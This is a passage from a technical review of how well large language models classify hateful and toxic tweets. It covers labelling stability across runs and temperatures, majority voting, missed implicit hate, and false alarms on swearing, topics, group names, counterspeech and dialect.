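| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Setting the temperature to 0 removed about four fifths of the variation for GPT-4o-mini and less than half of it for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that batching and floating-point arithmetic probably caused the rest. But the experiment also randomized the order of the two answers between trials, and a model that favors whichever answer comes first would change its verdict for that reason alone. One question had a flip rate of 50% at T = 0, about what such a bias would produce. A tweet classifier doesn't compare two answers, so 7.9% is probably too high an estimate for it. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which made the verdicts harder.

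The variation was uneven across questions, as the formula for two labels would predict. At T = 1, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 28% of the questions, but its flip rate was above 20% on another 28%. An average flip rate for a set of tweets can hide the same pattern, where most tweets always get the same label and a few get one almost at random.

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to vary than models that reply with a single label. A reasoning model may write a thousand tokens first, and if rounding changes any of them, everything after that point can change too. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would contain at least one change 63% of the time. This may be why DeepSeek's repeated runs agreed with a kappa of only about 0.8 even at T = 0, while the light Gemini model gave identical results each time.

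In preliminary tests, for which they give no figures, Weber and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were no more repeatable at T = 0 than at T = 1. They therefore left the temperature at 1, ran every test three times and averaged the scores. They suggest that temperature has no effect on an answer as short as yes or no. The formula doesn't support that as a general rule, since a single token is still drawn at random. More likely, GPT-4o strongly favored one answer for most of the comments, so there was little variation to remove.

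A hosted model is the wrong choice for a user who needs exactly the same labels every time. González-Bustamante found complete reproducibility only with open models run at the minimum temperature on a local computer, where the user controls the software, hardware and batches.

### Voting over several runs

Another way to get steadier labels is to send the same request several times and keep the label that comes up most often. If the model gives one label in 80% of its replies, that label wins a vote of three when it comes up two or three times:

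0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

For a vote of five, the same sum over three, four and five occurrences gives 0.942. The table shows how often the model's usual label wins the vote.

| Share of single replies | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Voting helps most with tweets in the middle of the table, because at 95% the label was already stable and at 55% even five runs leave it close to chance. Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. On average, a single trial matched the verdict of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and it took 11 to reach 95%. For the roughly half of the questions with a flip rate of 10% or more, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

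Pooling repeated answers made Reiss's labels clearly more consistent. With ten answers per text, alpha between the two temperature settings rose from 0.75 to 0.91. At T = 1, pooling five answers at a time raised alpha for repeated labels to 0.85, above the 0.8 threshold. Reiss recommends taking the majority label from at least three answers, and still insists on checking the result against human labels.

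That check matters because the vote favors the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. If the model mislabels a tweet 80% of the time, a single request is right 20% of the time, a vote of three 10.4%, and a vote of five only 5.8%. Yagubyan describes the verdicts that differ from the majority as "incorrect", but the majority verdict is only the model's most frequent answer, and the study has no independent record of which answer was better.

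Whether voting improves accuracy depends on how often the usual label is right. If the model gives its usual label 80% of the time on each of 100 borderline tweets, and that label is right for 60 of them, single requests would get about 56 right on average, a vote of three 58 and a vote of five 59. The figure approaches 60 as votes are added, but a single request at T = 0 also gets 60 because it returns the most likely label.

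For a classifier that replies with just a label, a temperature of 0 therefore gives nearly the same result as a vote over a very large number of runs, but needs only one request. This suggests that the HASOC entry would have scored higher at T = 0 than at 0.7 to 0.9, as long as the model's preferred label was right more often than not on borderline tweets. The gain would have been small, because most tweets are not borderline. Deroy and Maity did not test T = 0.

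Voting over repeated runs is more useful when the user can't set the temperature to 0 or when the model reasons before it answers. If the model reasons first, random choices along the way can lead to different conclusions, and a single run at T = 0 follows only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the most common label. Voting over differently worded prompts, as in the study of misogynistic Reddit posts, is a separate method. Different prompts can lead to different mistakes, so voting can cancel errors that would recur if one prompt were repeated.

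In a majority vote of three, the program can skip the third request if the first two replies agree, because the third cannot change the outcome. When 80% of replies to a tweet would give one label and 20% the other, the first two agree 68% of the time, and the program averages 2.32 requests. Most tweets have a much clearer label than that and would need only two.

A majority vote is also only one way to combine the replies. Suppose the model answers HOF in 20% of its replies to a tweet. A majority of three would flag the tweet about 10% of the time. A rule that flags it if any of the three replies is HOF would do so 49% of the time, and a rule that requires all three would do so less than 1% of the time. Flagging on any HOF reply suits a platform with human reviewers, and requiring all three suits one that removes tweets automatically.

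Disagreement between runs is useful because it identifies the tweets that are hard for the model to classify. Pinhanez and colleagues checked whether consistent answers were more often correct. For the small Llama model, 73% of consistent answers were right at a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, 86% were right, though far fewer answers were consistent. Answers vary more by chance at a higher temperature, so getting the same answer ten times is stronger evidence that it is correct. Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since the model gave a consistent wrong answer to 22% of all the questions at 0.3.

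A moderation team could use this to send tweets with split votes to a person. If the model replies with only a label and the provider returns token probabilities, one request is enough to find these tweets, because it directly gives the two label probabilities that ten requests at T = 1 only roughly estimate. This works less well with a reasoning model, because the text it writes before the label has usually already settled the answer. The label then gets a probability close to 1 even if another run would have reached the opposite answer.

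### Fixed temperatures, updates and retirement

Some models have a fixed temperature. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, ran only at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5 returned an error if a request set any other value. Code written for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the temperature at 0 can therefore fail when somebody switches to one of these models, and deleting the setting brings back the randomness it was meant to prevent. On such models, repeated runs are the only way to measure how stable the labels are.

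Recent benchmarks deal with this by testing models at their default temperature as well as at zero. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests more than 50 models on whether a sentence contains a grammar or spelling mistake, a yes-or-no question much like those in hate detection. It runs each model once at T = 0 and three times at its default temperature, and reports both the average and the worst of the three runs. The worst run is useful to anyone who will label each tweet only once, since they can't know whether their run was good or bad.

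Deroy and Maity's three scores would have been much more informative with repeated runs at two temperatures. Three runs at one temperature would have shown how much the scores vary by chance, and three more at another would have shown whether temperature made any further difference. They could also have counted the tweets that changed label without making any extra requests.

Repeated runs also can't protect against a change in the model. A general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to whichever release OpenAI offered at the time, so the same code could reach a different model a few months later. A dated name, such as the "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" that Weber and colleagues used, fixes the release until the provider withdraws it. Reiss handled the problem by recording the date, 1 April 2023.

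Switching to a new model can change more labels than any amount of rerunning the old one. Yagubyan's two models were neighbouring generations from the same company, yet their majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Repeated runs of the same model agreed far more often than the two models did. Voting across runs would not have reduced the difference, because the verdicts were already majority votes. The questions were few and deliberately close, so two models would probably agree on a larger share of ordinary tweets.

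Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo have had to make such a change because OpenAI retired the model. The open models in these experiments don't have this problem. For example, anyone can still download Flan-T5-XXL and repeat the test by Masud and colleagues. Tichý and colleagues point out that nobody can run a withdrawn model on a new task, so it can never be compared with later models on tests created after its retirement.

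Before a provider retires a model, users can run it at least twice on a few hundred human-labelled tweets and save its labels. The difference between the runs shows how many labels change by chance. If the old model's runs differ on 1% of the tweets, and the new model differs from the old one on 8%, most of those changes are due to the switch. The human labels show whether the changes are improvements.

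## Hateful tweets the model misses

With a strict yes-or-no prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed two thirds of the hateful comments that Li and colleagues gave it. Recall alone doesn't show what the missed comments have in common. Sometimes the words themselves are hostile and the model misreads them. Sometimes the hostility depends on coded language, a tone of voice or an earlier tweet, and even a human reader may not be able to recognize it from the text alone.

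### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short texts that check one ability and share one correct label. For example, a model should label a sentence declaring hatred of women as hateful, but not the same sentence about pizza. HateCheck, the English suite that Melis and colleagues used to compare definitions, has 29 such tests. Its creators based them on earlier research and on interviews with civil society groups.

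Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 0 on HateCheck, a version of it with 36,582 sentences in ten other languages, and a test suite about emoji. Their prompt defined hate speech as abuse of a protected group or its members, listed the protected groups, and asked for only a yes or no answer. The table shows the share of sentences the model labelled correctly in six of the tests.

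| Test | Correct label | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion towards a group | hateful | 99.3% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Implicit derogation of a group | hateful | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 89.0% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 99.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Positive statement about a group | not hateful | 100% | 97.1% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
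| Abuse of one person, not as a group member | not hateful | 58.5% | 44.6% | 32.3% | 37.5% |
| Condemning hate while quoting it | not hateful | 41.0% | 31.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |

In English, the model caught at least 97% of the sentences in every hateful test. Its errors were mainly non-hateful sentences that it labeled hateful, especially ones that quote hate in order to condemn it. In most of the remaining languages, its results were closer to those in Spanish than to those in Hindi or Arabic.

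Das and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.7% for hateful English sentences and 78.6% for harmless ones, but these figures are the share of each class that the model got right. The model flagged about a fifth of the harmless sentences, and that many false alarms would limit F1 for the hateful class to about 95%. The paper gives the size of every emoji test, and across those tests the share of hateful sentences caught is exactly the 88.6% it reports as F1. On this reading, the model missed 0.3% of hateful sentences in English, 3.7% in Hindi and 6.7% in Arabic. Some of the Hindi and Arabic misses were replies without a label, in some of which the model described itself as an English language model.

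The 0.3% miss rate on HateCheck is far below the two thirds in Li and colleagues' test. One reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given this prompt, labelled text as hateful very readily, which lowers the miss rate on any test made up of hateful sentences. Another is that HateCheck's sentences are short, clean and written to be unambiguous. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used a GPT model to write more natural sentences that test the same abilities. On three of the tests, HateBERT, a trained classifier, was up to 30% less accurate on the new sentences than on the originals. Passing HateCheck is a minimum requirement, and the result is a poor guide to how much hate a model will miss on Twitter.

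### Hate without hateful words

Implicit hate contains no slur or open insult, so the reader has to infer the hostility. *Latent Hatred* (2021) presents the collection of extremist tweets that Roy and colleagues used and examines 100 hateful ones that a trained BERT model missed. In 19%, the hate lay in an implied link between two clauses, such as a kind word about a man followed by the remark that he is white. Idioms accounted for 17%, and irony and coded symbols for 15% each.

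Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave 795 of the implicitly hateful tweets to ChatGPT in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They asked about each tweet three times and combined the answers. ChatGPT classified 636 tweets (80%) as hateful, 146 as not hateful and 13 as uncertain. This recall is high, but they asked whether each tweet was "implicitly hateful", which somewhat encourages a yes, and they included no harmless tweets.

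Roy and colleagues' sample included harmless tweets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common error on it was labeling them implicitly hateful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) also found GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models oversensitive when detecting implicit hate. The 80% therefore probably came with many false alarms.

Newer models do not always miss fewer hateful texts. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 texts for each of six minority groups. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of short machine-written texts about minority groups in which nearly all the toxic ones are implicit.

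| Method | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 42.2% | 97.7% |
| With labelled examples | 51.3% | 96.5% |
| Reasoning step by step | 59.3% | 95.5% |
| Consulting an agent with background on the group | 75.0% | 96.9% |

When prompted with only an instruction, Gemini missed more than half the hateful texts but rarely flagged a harmless one. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to do the opposite. Gemini's recall ranged from 22% on texts about Asian people to 75% on texts about Black people, though the samples for each group are small.

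In the last row, a moderator agent can consult a second agent, which is given Wikipedia articles about the group in question. One text expressed a wish to return to how things used to be in the American South, which is easier to recognise as hateful when read alongside an article on slavery and segregation. Gemini's training data must have included that history, so the articles probably help by making the model use what it has already learned. Without the consultation, the moderator caught only about 35% of the hateful texts.

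Roy and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 Turbo background information by naming the group each tweet targeted. Macro-F1 on the extremist tweets rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But the prompt listed the target of harmless tweets as "none", which nearly reveals the correct label.

GPT-5 still struggles with implicit hate. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, implicit hate makes up only 7% of the hate but about 22% of what GPT-5 missed. If the test texts have the same mix as the whole dataset, GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely to miss an implicitly hateful text as an explicitly hateful one. For a Llama-3 model trained on the data, implicit hate made up 31% of the misses, so on the same assumption it was about six times as likely to miss an implicit text. GPT-5's advantage came partly from flagging metaphors readily, including harmless ones.

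In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against human labels on texts written by other language models, covering all kinds of hate. It caught 92% of the hateful texts, and about 18% of the texts it flagged were harmless. They also cite recent work in which systems that catch explicit hate fail when hostility is presented as a reasoned argument. Similarly, *ImpScore* (2024) shows that detection rates for GPT-4 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell on most of the paper's datasets as sentences became more implicit.

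Irony is harder to measure. Roy and colleagues' three models all wrongly labelled one ironic post as normal. The post parodies the film disclaimer that no animals were harmed, replacing "animals" with the n-word. Roy and colleagues attribute the error to the word "no", but the joke is probably a large part of the difficulty. A stronger model ought to catch it, because the post contains everything a reader needs to recognize the hate. Other ironic tweets read as sincere unless the reader knows what the author believes.

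The model can also miss hateful tweets that use coded terms, because on its own it can only recognize codes that were in its training data. Das and colleagues did not test coded terms. For a newer code, the user has to explain its meaning in the prompt.

### Emoji

An emoji can replace a word, add a feeling or contradict the sentence it follows. The emoji suite that Das and colleagues used has 3,930 short English texts, made up of seven kinds of hateful text plus variants, for instance with the emoji removed or the target changed to something harmless.

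GPT-3.5 Turbo did well when an emoji replaced a single word. It caught 98.3% of the texts in which the emoji replaced a violent verb and 97.5% of those in which it replaced the name of the group. It caught 74.0% when emoji replaced both the group and another key word. Its rate was lowest, at 63.9%, for openly hateful statements that ended in a cheerful emoji. Statements of this kind made up 159 of the 302 hateful texts that the model missed in the whole suite.

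The words alone made those 159 texts hateful. The model caught 98.9% of the suite's variants that left out the cheerful emoji. It had all the information it needed but gave the emoji too much weight, an error a better model could avoid.

Another test pairs a neutral statement that the writer's new manager belongs to some group with an angry-face emoji. The suite labels this hateful, and GPT-3.5 Turbo classified it as hateful 85.1% of the time. But someone who posts this on Twitter may be angry about the manager's first decision rather than the manager's religion. The emoji doesn't show which, so a model that doesn't classify the tweet as hateful isn't obviously wrong.

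Das and colleagues tested emoji only in English and only on this model. The studies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 above did not test emoji separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap newer models have closed.

### Spelling, script and mixed languages

When a word is misspelt, the model has to work out what it stands for from the rest of the sentence. HateCheck has five tests of this, including missing letters and missing spaces. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught at least 99.3% of the hateful sentences in each. Smaller models have had more trouble. Averaged over the definitions Melis and colleagues tried, Mistral 7B missed 24% to 33% of the sentences in four of the spelling tests. Llama-3 8B missed no more than about 8%, although it may have seen HateCheck in training.

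Results varied more in other languages. For Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, as people often type it in chats, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75.9% of the hateful sentences correctly. It labelled about 4% as not hateful and gave no label to the other 20%. A program that treats no answer as NOT would therefore miss about a quarter of the hateful sentences, but sending the unanswered ones to a reviewer would reduce that to about 4%.

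Roy and colleagues attribute some misses to a "vocabulary gap", where the model doesn't know a word, such as a slur blended from two words. They attribute others to words that have both an innocent and an abusive meaning. One of their examples is the caption of a photograph taken in a lesbian bar in Paris, which includes the photographer's name. The dataset labels it offensive and the models called it normal, but most people would probably agree with the models.

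Many tweets mix two languages or use the script of one for the other. Das and colleagues left mixed text out. The nearest evidence on GPT-3.5 is *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, on Urdu in Latin script, whose scores match those in Zubair's thesis. It reports a recall of 0.81 without examples and 0.90 with them, which suggests that examples help the model find toxic comments. But these recalls are averages over the toxic and the harmless class. With 18% of the comments toxic and an accuracy of 0.723, the figures for the prompt without examples have to satisfy

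0.18 × R(toxic) + 0.82 × R(harmless) = 0.723

(R(toxic) + R(harmless)) / 2 = 0.813

where R is the recall for each class. The solution is about 0.95 for toxic comments and 0.67 for harmless ones. The same sums for the prompt with examples give about 0.88 and 0.92. The examples therefore made GPT-3.5 miss more toxic comments, about 12% instead of 5%, and the improvement came from flagging far fewer harmless ones.

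*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 sentences checked by native speakers. The models tested did worst on slang and also did poorly on implicit hate. Local slang is probably rare in their training text, so adding more text that contains it should help. Tonneau and colleagues likewise found that detection on Twitter was especially poor for non-European languages.

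### Replies cut off from the tweet they answer

If somebody tweets that all members of a religion are criminals and somebody else replies, "Couldn't have put it better myself," the reply supports the hate, but a classifier that is given only the reply can't detect that.

HASOC ran a task on this problem in 2023, using Twitter conversations about Indian news in a mixture of Hindi and English. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2023* (Madhu, Satapara and colleagues, 2023) defines standalone hate as a post that is hateful, offensive or profane by itself, and contextual hate as a comment or reply that supports such content in the post above it. Of the 732 direct comments on tweets in the test set, 141 were standalone hate, 68 were contextual hate and 523 were neither.

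About a third of the hateful comments (68 of 209) were hateful only because of the tweet they answered. Even a classifier that judged every comment perfectly by its own words would have a recall of 67%. The share of hateful comments that depend on context varies with the conversations, and the organisers picked news stories likely to attract abuse. In the previous year's training data, that share was 23%.

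The contest's winning team joined each comment to the text above it and classified the result with a trained model, scoring an F1 of 0.81 at separating hateful or offensive comments (HOF) from the rest (NOT). Distinguishing standalone hate, contextual hate and neither was harder, with a best score of 0.65. There is no matching run without the parent tweet, so it is unclear how much including it helped. The rules also barred large models, so there is no result for a prompted one.

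Context can also remove a hateful label. Madhu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relabelled a set of tweets with the preceding messages available. Almost half of the tweets first labelled abusive no longer were. In another study of Reddit posts, seeing the previous post changed the judgement on more than 30% of the items in the hate class.

A prompt can include the parent tweet in a separate field, with an instruction to label only the reply. This could have made GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flag replies that object to a hateful parent. The model flagged 59% of English sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and such a reply looks much the same when it appears beside the parent. Anyone who adds the parent should check the labels of replies that disagree with it as well as those that agree.

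The meaning of some tweets depends on facts outside the thread. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) lists "context-dependent" hate as one of three kinds of implicit hate. Its example, in Chinese, praises somebody's skilful movements and calls the person a cotton picker. The comment reads as a racist joke if it is about a Black athlete, but it doesn't identify the person. A video or photograph might show who it is, if the program passed it to the model.

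### Weak model or missing context

The second half of Huang and colleagues' experiment shows one way to tell these causes apart. They asked crowdworkers to judge the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful, scoring each answer +1 for hateful, 0 for unsure and −1 for not hateful. Workers who saw only the tweet averaged −0.41, so they mostly agreed with ChatGPT. Workers who also read ChatGPT's explanation averaged −0.52. Those who read the explanation from the original dataset, which spells out the implied message, averaged +0.29.

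One tweet asked whether identitarianism, a far-right movement, had better prospects than the alt-right label. The dataset's explanation is that the tweet implies non-white people are enemies. ChatGPT's three answers on whether it was hateful were "unclear", "yes" and "no". The question contains nothing hostile, and the case for labeling it hateful rests largely on who asked it, someone the researchers had found through extremist groups. Neither ChatGPT nor the crowdworkers were given that information.

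The +0.29 doesn't prove that the dataset's labels are right, since the workers moved towards whichever explanation they read. Hu and Lee (2026) note in *HateXScore* that indirect wording in this collection led to inconsistent labels, so a model can reason well and still be marked wrong. Some of the misses in every implicit-hate score come from disputable labels like these.

A moderation team can run the same check on the tweets its own model misses, using reviewers who haven't seen the labels. If the reviewers recognise the hate from the tweet alone, using a stronger model, asking it to reason first or writing a clearer instruction may fix the error. If they recognise it only after reading the thread or the author's other posts, the prompt needs that material, and changing the model won't help. If they still disagree after reading everything, the team has to decide what its policy says before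 it can count the tweet as a miss.

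## Harmless tweets the model flags

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the policy. A classifier should flag the tweet with swearing about a cancelled train under HASOC's labels, but not under X's rule on hateful conduct. GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged a great many tweets that are harmless under almost any policy.

The clearest figures come from the 1,000 Spanish tweets about protests that González-Bustamante used. Two coders labelled each tweet as toxic or not and almost always agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). "Toxic" meant rude enough to drive people out of the discussion, as it did for Li and colleagues. The prompt gave the models the same definition and no examples. The table also includes two open models and Perspective, a trained classifier from Google. The last column is based on about 53% of the tweets being toxic, a share inferred from precision, recall and accuracy.

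| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.616 | 0.998 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 0.737 | 0.953 | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.690 | 0.989 | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.695 | 0.985 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.991 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.659 | 0.931 | 55% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral | 0.859 | 0.813 | 15% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.55 | 0.975 | 0.800 | 2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo missed only about one toxic tweet in the whole set because it flagged 86% of all the tweets. Its successors caught nearly as many toxic tweets with fewer false alarms, though even GPT-4o flagged two in five harmless tweets. These false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary feed, because González-Bustamante drew equal numbers of tweets from each fifth of Perspective's toxicity scale, which brings in many borderline cases. The design may also make Perspective look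 better than it is, since the coders used its definition of toxicity. At its standard cut-off of 0.7, Perspective raised no false alarms but missed nearly half of the toxic tweets.

Some newer models, by contrast, miss harmful items more often than they flag harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items from seven safety collections, half of them harmful. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, while the older gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a post in which the writer disclosed something personal. Part of that may come from the format, because "flag" was always option A and a model that favours the first option would flag nearly everything. A version of the same Llama model trained to reason before answering flagged only 16.5%.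 Many of the items are requests to chatbots or descriptions of actions, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the models would classify tweets.

### Swearing

Most of HASOC's HOF tweets are not hate. A classifier that reproduced the 2021 training labels exactly would get a perfect score in the contest, but if a platform that bans only hate used the same classifier, 73% of the tweets it flagged would be false alarms.

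The same mismatch can occur in research. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* gave GPT-4o only comments that human annotators had cleared and asked whether they were toxic. The comments came from three collections, and each collection's annotators had looked for something different. GPT-4o mini sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive words.

| Collection | What the annotators looked for | Flagged, with offensive words | Flagged, without |
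|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | toxicity | 49% | 6% |
| SBIC | offensiveness | 36% | 7% |
| IsHate | hate speech | 73% | 8% |

The 73% for IsHate is misleading. IsHate counts a comment that insults one person in foul language as harmless because it is not hate speech, but a model asked whether the comment is toxic can fairly answer "yes". Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about fifty news sites, is the fairest test because its annotators also judged toxicity. On it, GPT-4o still flagged about half of the harmless comments with offensive words, roughly nine times the rate for harmless comments without such words.

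GPT-4o flagged fewer harmless comments when it rated them from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as toxic. With this stricter threshold, it flagged 17% of the Civil Comments with offensive words and under 1% of those without. The test included only harmless comments, so it can't show how many toxic comments the threshold would miss.

Across the three collections, 42% of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments that contained no offensive words. The study also ran eleven models on Civil Comments, and all of them flagged comments with offensive words more often than those without. The larger models in each group raised fewer false alarms than the smaller ones.

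### Topics that set the model off

The same study collected mistakes from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B to find out what else triggers a false alarm. It gave each model harmless news comments of fewer than ten words with no offensive language, and kept up to 5,000 that the model called toxic. GPT-4 Turbo made so few of these mistakes that the study found only 1,210. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

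When asked to justify these answers, the models gave stock phrases about belittling and insulting people, so the researchers asked each model who had most likely written the comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated argument on an online forum. A second model turned the comments, the descriptions and 25 topics into vectors. For each topic, the researchers calculated the share of descriptions that were closer to it than the original comment was, minus the share that were further away. They repeated this for comments that the model had correctly left unflagged, and compared the results.

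The topics of debate, conspiracy and politics were strongly linked to false alarms in all three models, as was the internet for Llama-3.1 8B. The links to racial groups and gender were much weaker. The strength of the links varied most by topic for GPT-4 Turbo, although it raised the fewest false alarms, and least for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers acknowledge that a description written on request is weak evidence of why a model flagged something, and they followed it with a more direct test. They put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and counted how many were rated 4 or 5 for toxicity.

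| Speaker named in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Naming a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms, from 49 comments to 107. Its decisions changed the most of any model's, although it had the most even pattern in the earlier analysis of descriptions. The descriptions seem to show which topics matter but give little indication of how much those topics sway a particular model. Some of the labels are also debatable, since many people would take "Silence would suit you better" as an insult.

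Short replies like "Yes you are" also address somebody. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models over-flag comments containing "you", more so on news sites than on forums. When Anthropic's Haiku model was asked about toxicity and checked against hate speech labels, its false alarm rate rose with a comment's depth in the conversation, by 0.70 percentage points per level on Reddit and 2.12 on the network Gab. The number of second-person words accounted for all of the rise on Reddit and half of it on Gab. Twitter replies often address people, so a classifier for them could well have the same fault.

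### Words for groups

*Don't Go To Extremes* looked for false alarms on posts that mention minorities without swearing, such as a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of black women in Maryland. The researchers removed posts with profanity, balanced hateful and harmless ones, and put six labelled examples in each prompt. On the collection of extremist tweets used in the tests of implicit hate, Mixtral flagged between 51% and 99% of the harmless posts, depending on the form of the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged between 20% and 32%, and its precision was about equal to its recall or a little higher. The paper's claim that the models are too sensitive therefore applies to Mixtral and Llama 2, not to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

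The prompts differed in two ways, and either could explain much of the gap between this result and the 71% on the protest tweets. González-Bustamante asked about toxicity, a label GPT-3.5 Turbo applies very broadly, and gave no examples. *Don't Go To Extremes* asked about hate and gave six examples.

The best evidence is that naming a group, by itself, no longer causes many false alarms in current models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from September 2026 on HateCheck, including 96 harmless sentence patterns that appear in identical form for seven groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people. On these patterns, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. The remaining differences in the full test came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. However, two of the four models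 missed more attacks on women than identical attacks on other groups.

All four models also failed on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Most of these shared errors were on abuse of a single person, which the models count as hate and HateCheck does not. This is again a difference of policy, and a user who wants HateCheck's narrower definition has to write it into the prompt.

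Trained classifiers have been worse at avoiding false flags. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* tested several on texts that language models had written about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%. One of the harmless texts read, "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. Trained classifiers probably make these mistakes because they tend to rely on keywords from the abusive posts they learned from.

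Overall scores can hide false alarms concentrated in one topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers on TikTok comments about immigration, some with human labels and some with labels from a language model. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set. Their share of false alarms was four to five times that for the classifiers trained on the model's labels, compared with 2.4 times for the one trained on human labels. Removing these comments from the test changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004 because there were only about 11 of them, but someone who often posts about border control would still notice the difference.

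### Quoting and condemning hate

People who argue against hate often have to repeat some of it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged most of the English HateCheck sentences that do so. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found much lower rates on replies that experts had written to hateful statements, with GPT-3.5 Turbo flagging 11.1% and GPT-4 8.9%. The texts probably account for the gap, since HateCheck's sentences repeat the hateful line while the expert replies mostly refute it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged only 3.4 words.

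The false alarm rate varied with the group being defended. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 14.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% for people of colour, 6.8% for Muslims, 2.4% for women and 0.4% for migrants. Both models also flagged a larger share of replies with quotation marks, about 29%, but there seem to have been only seven such replies, so the difference could be chance.

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. They explained that repeating hateful words does not make a text hateful, added examples of both cases, and told the model to reason step by step.

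| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| with the explanation | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| with examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| explanation, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full version removed more than four fifths of the false alarms and lowered recall by only 2.4 percentage points. This is one of the better results from changing a prompt's wording for any kind of tweet. Recall may fall further once people know about the rule because, as Gligorić and colleagues point out, somebody can present hate as a quotation.

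Replies to hate can look toxic even without the passages they quote. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed the quoted passages from such replies, replaced common slurs with "person" and found that the toxicity scores hardly changed. Many of the replies were presumably rude in their own words, and a model may be right to flag those as toxic.

### Dialect

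Most research on dialect concerns African American English. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on well-known hate speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Another team found the same tendency that year in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

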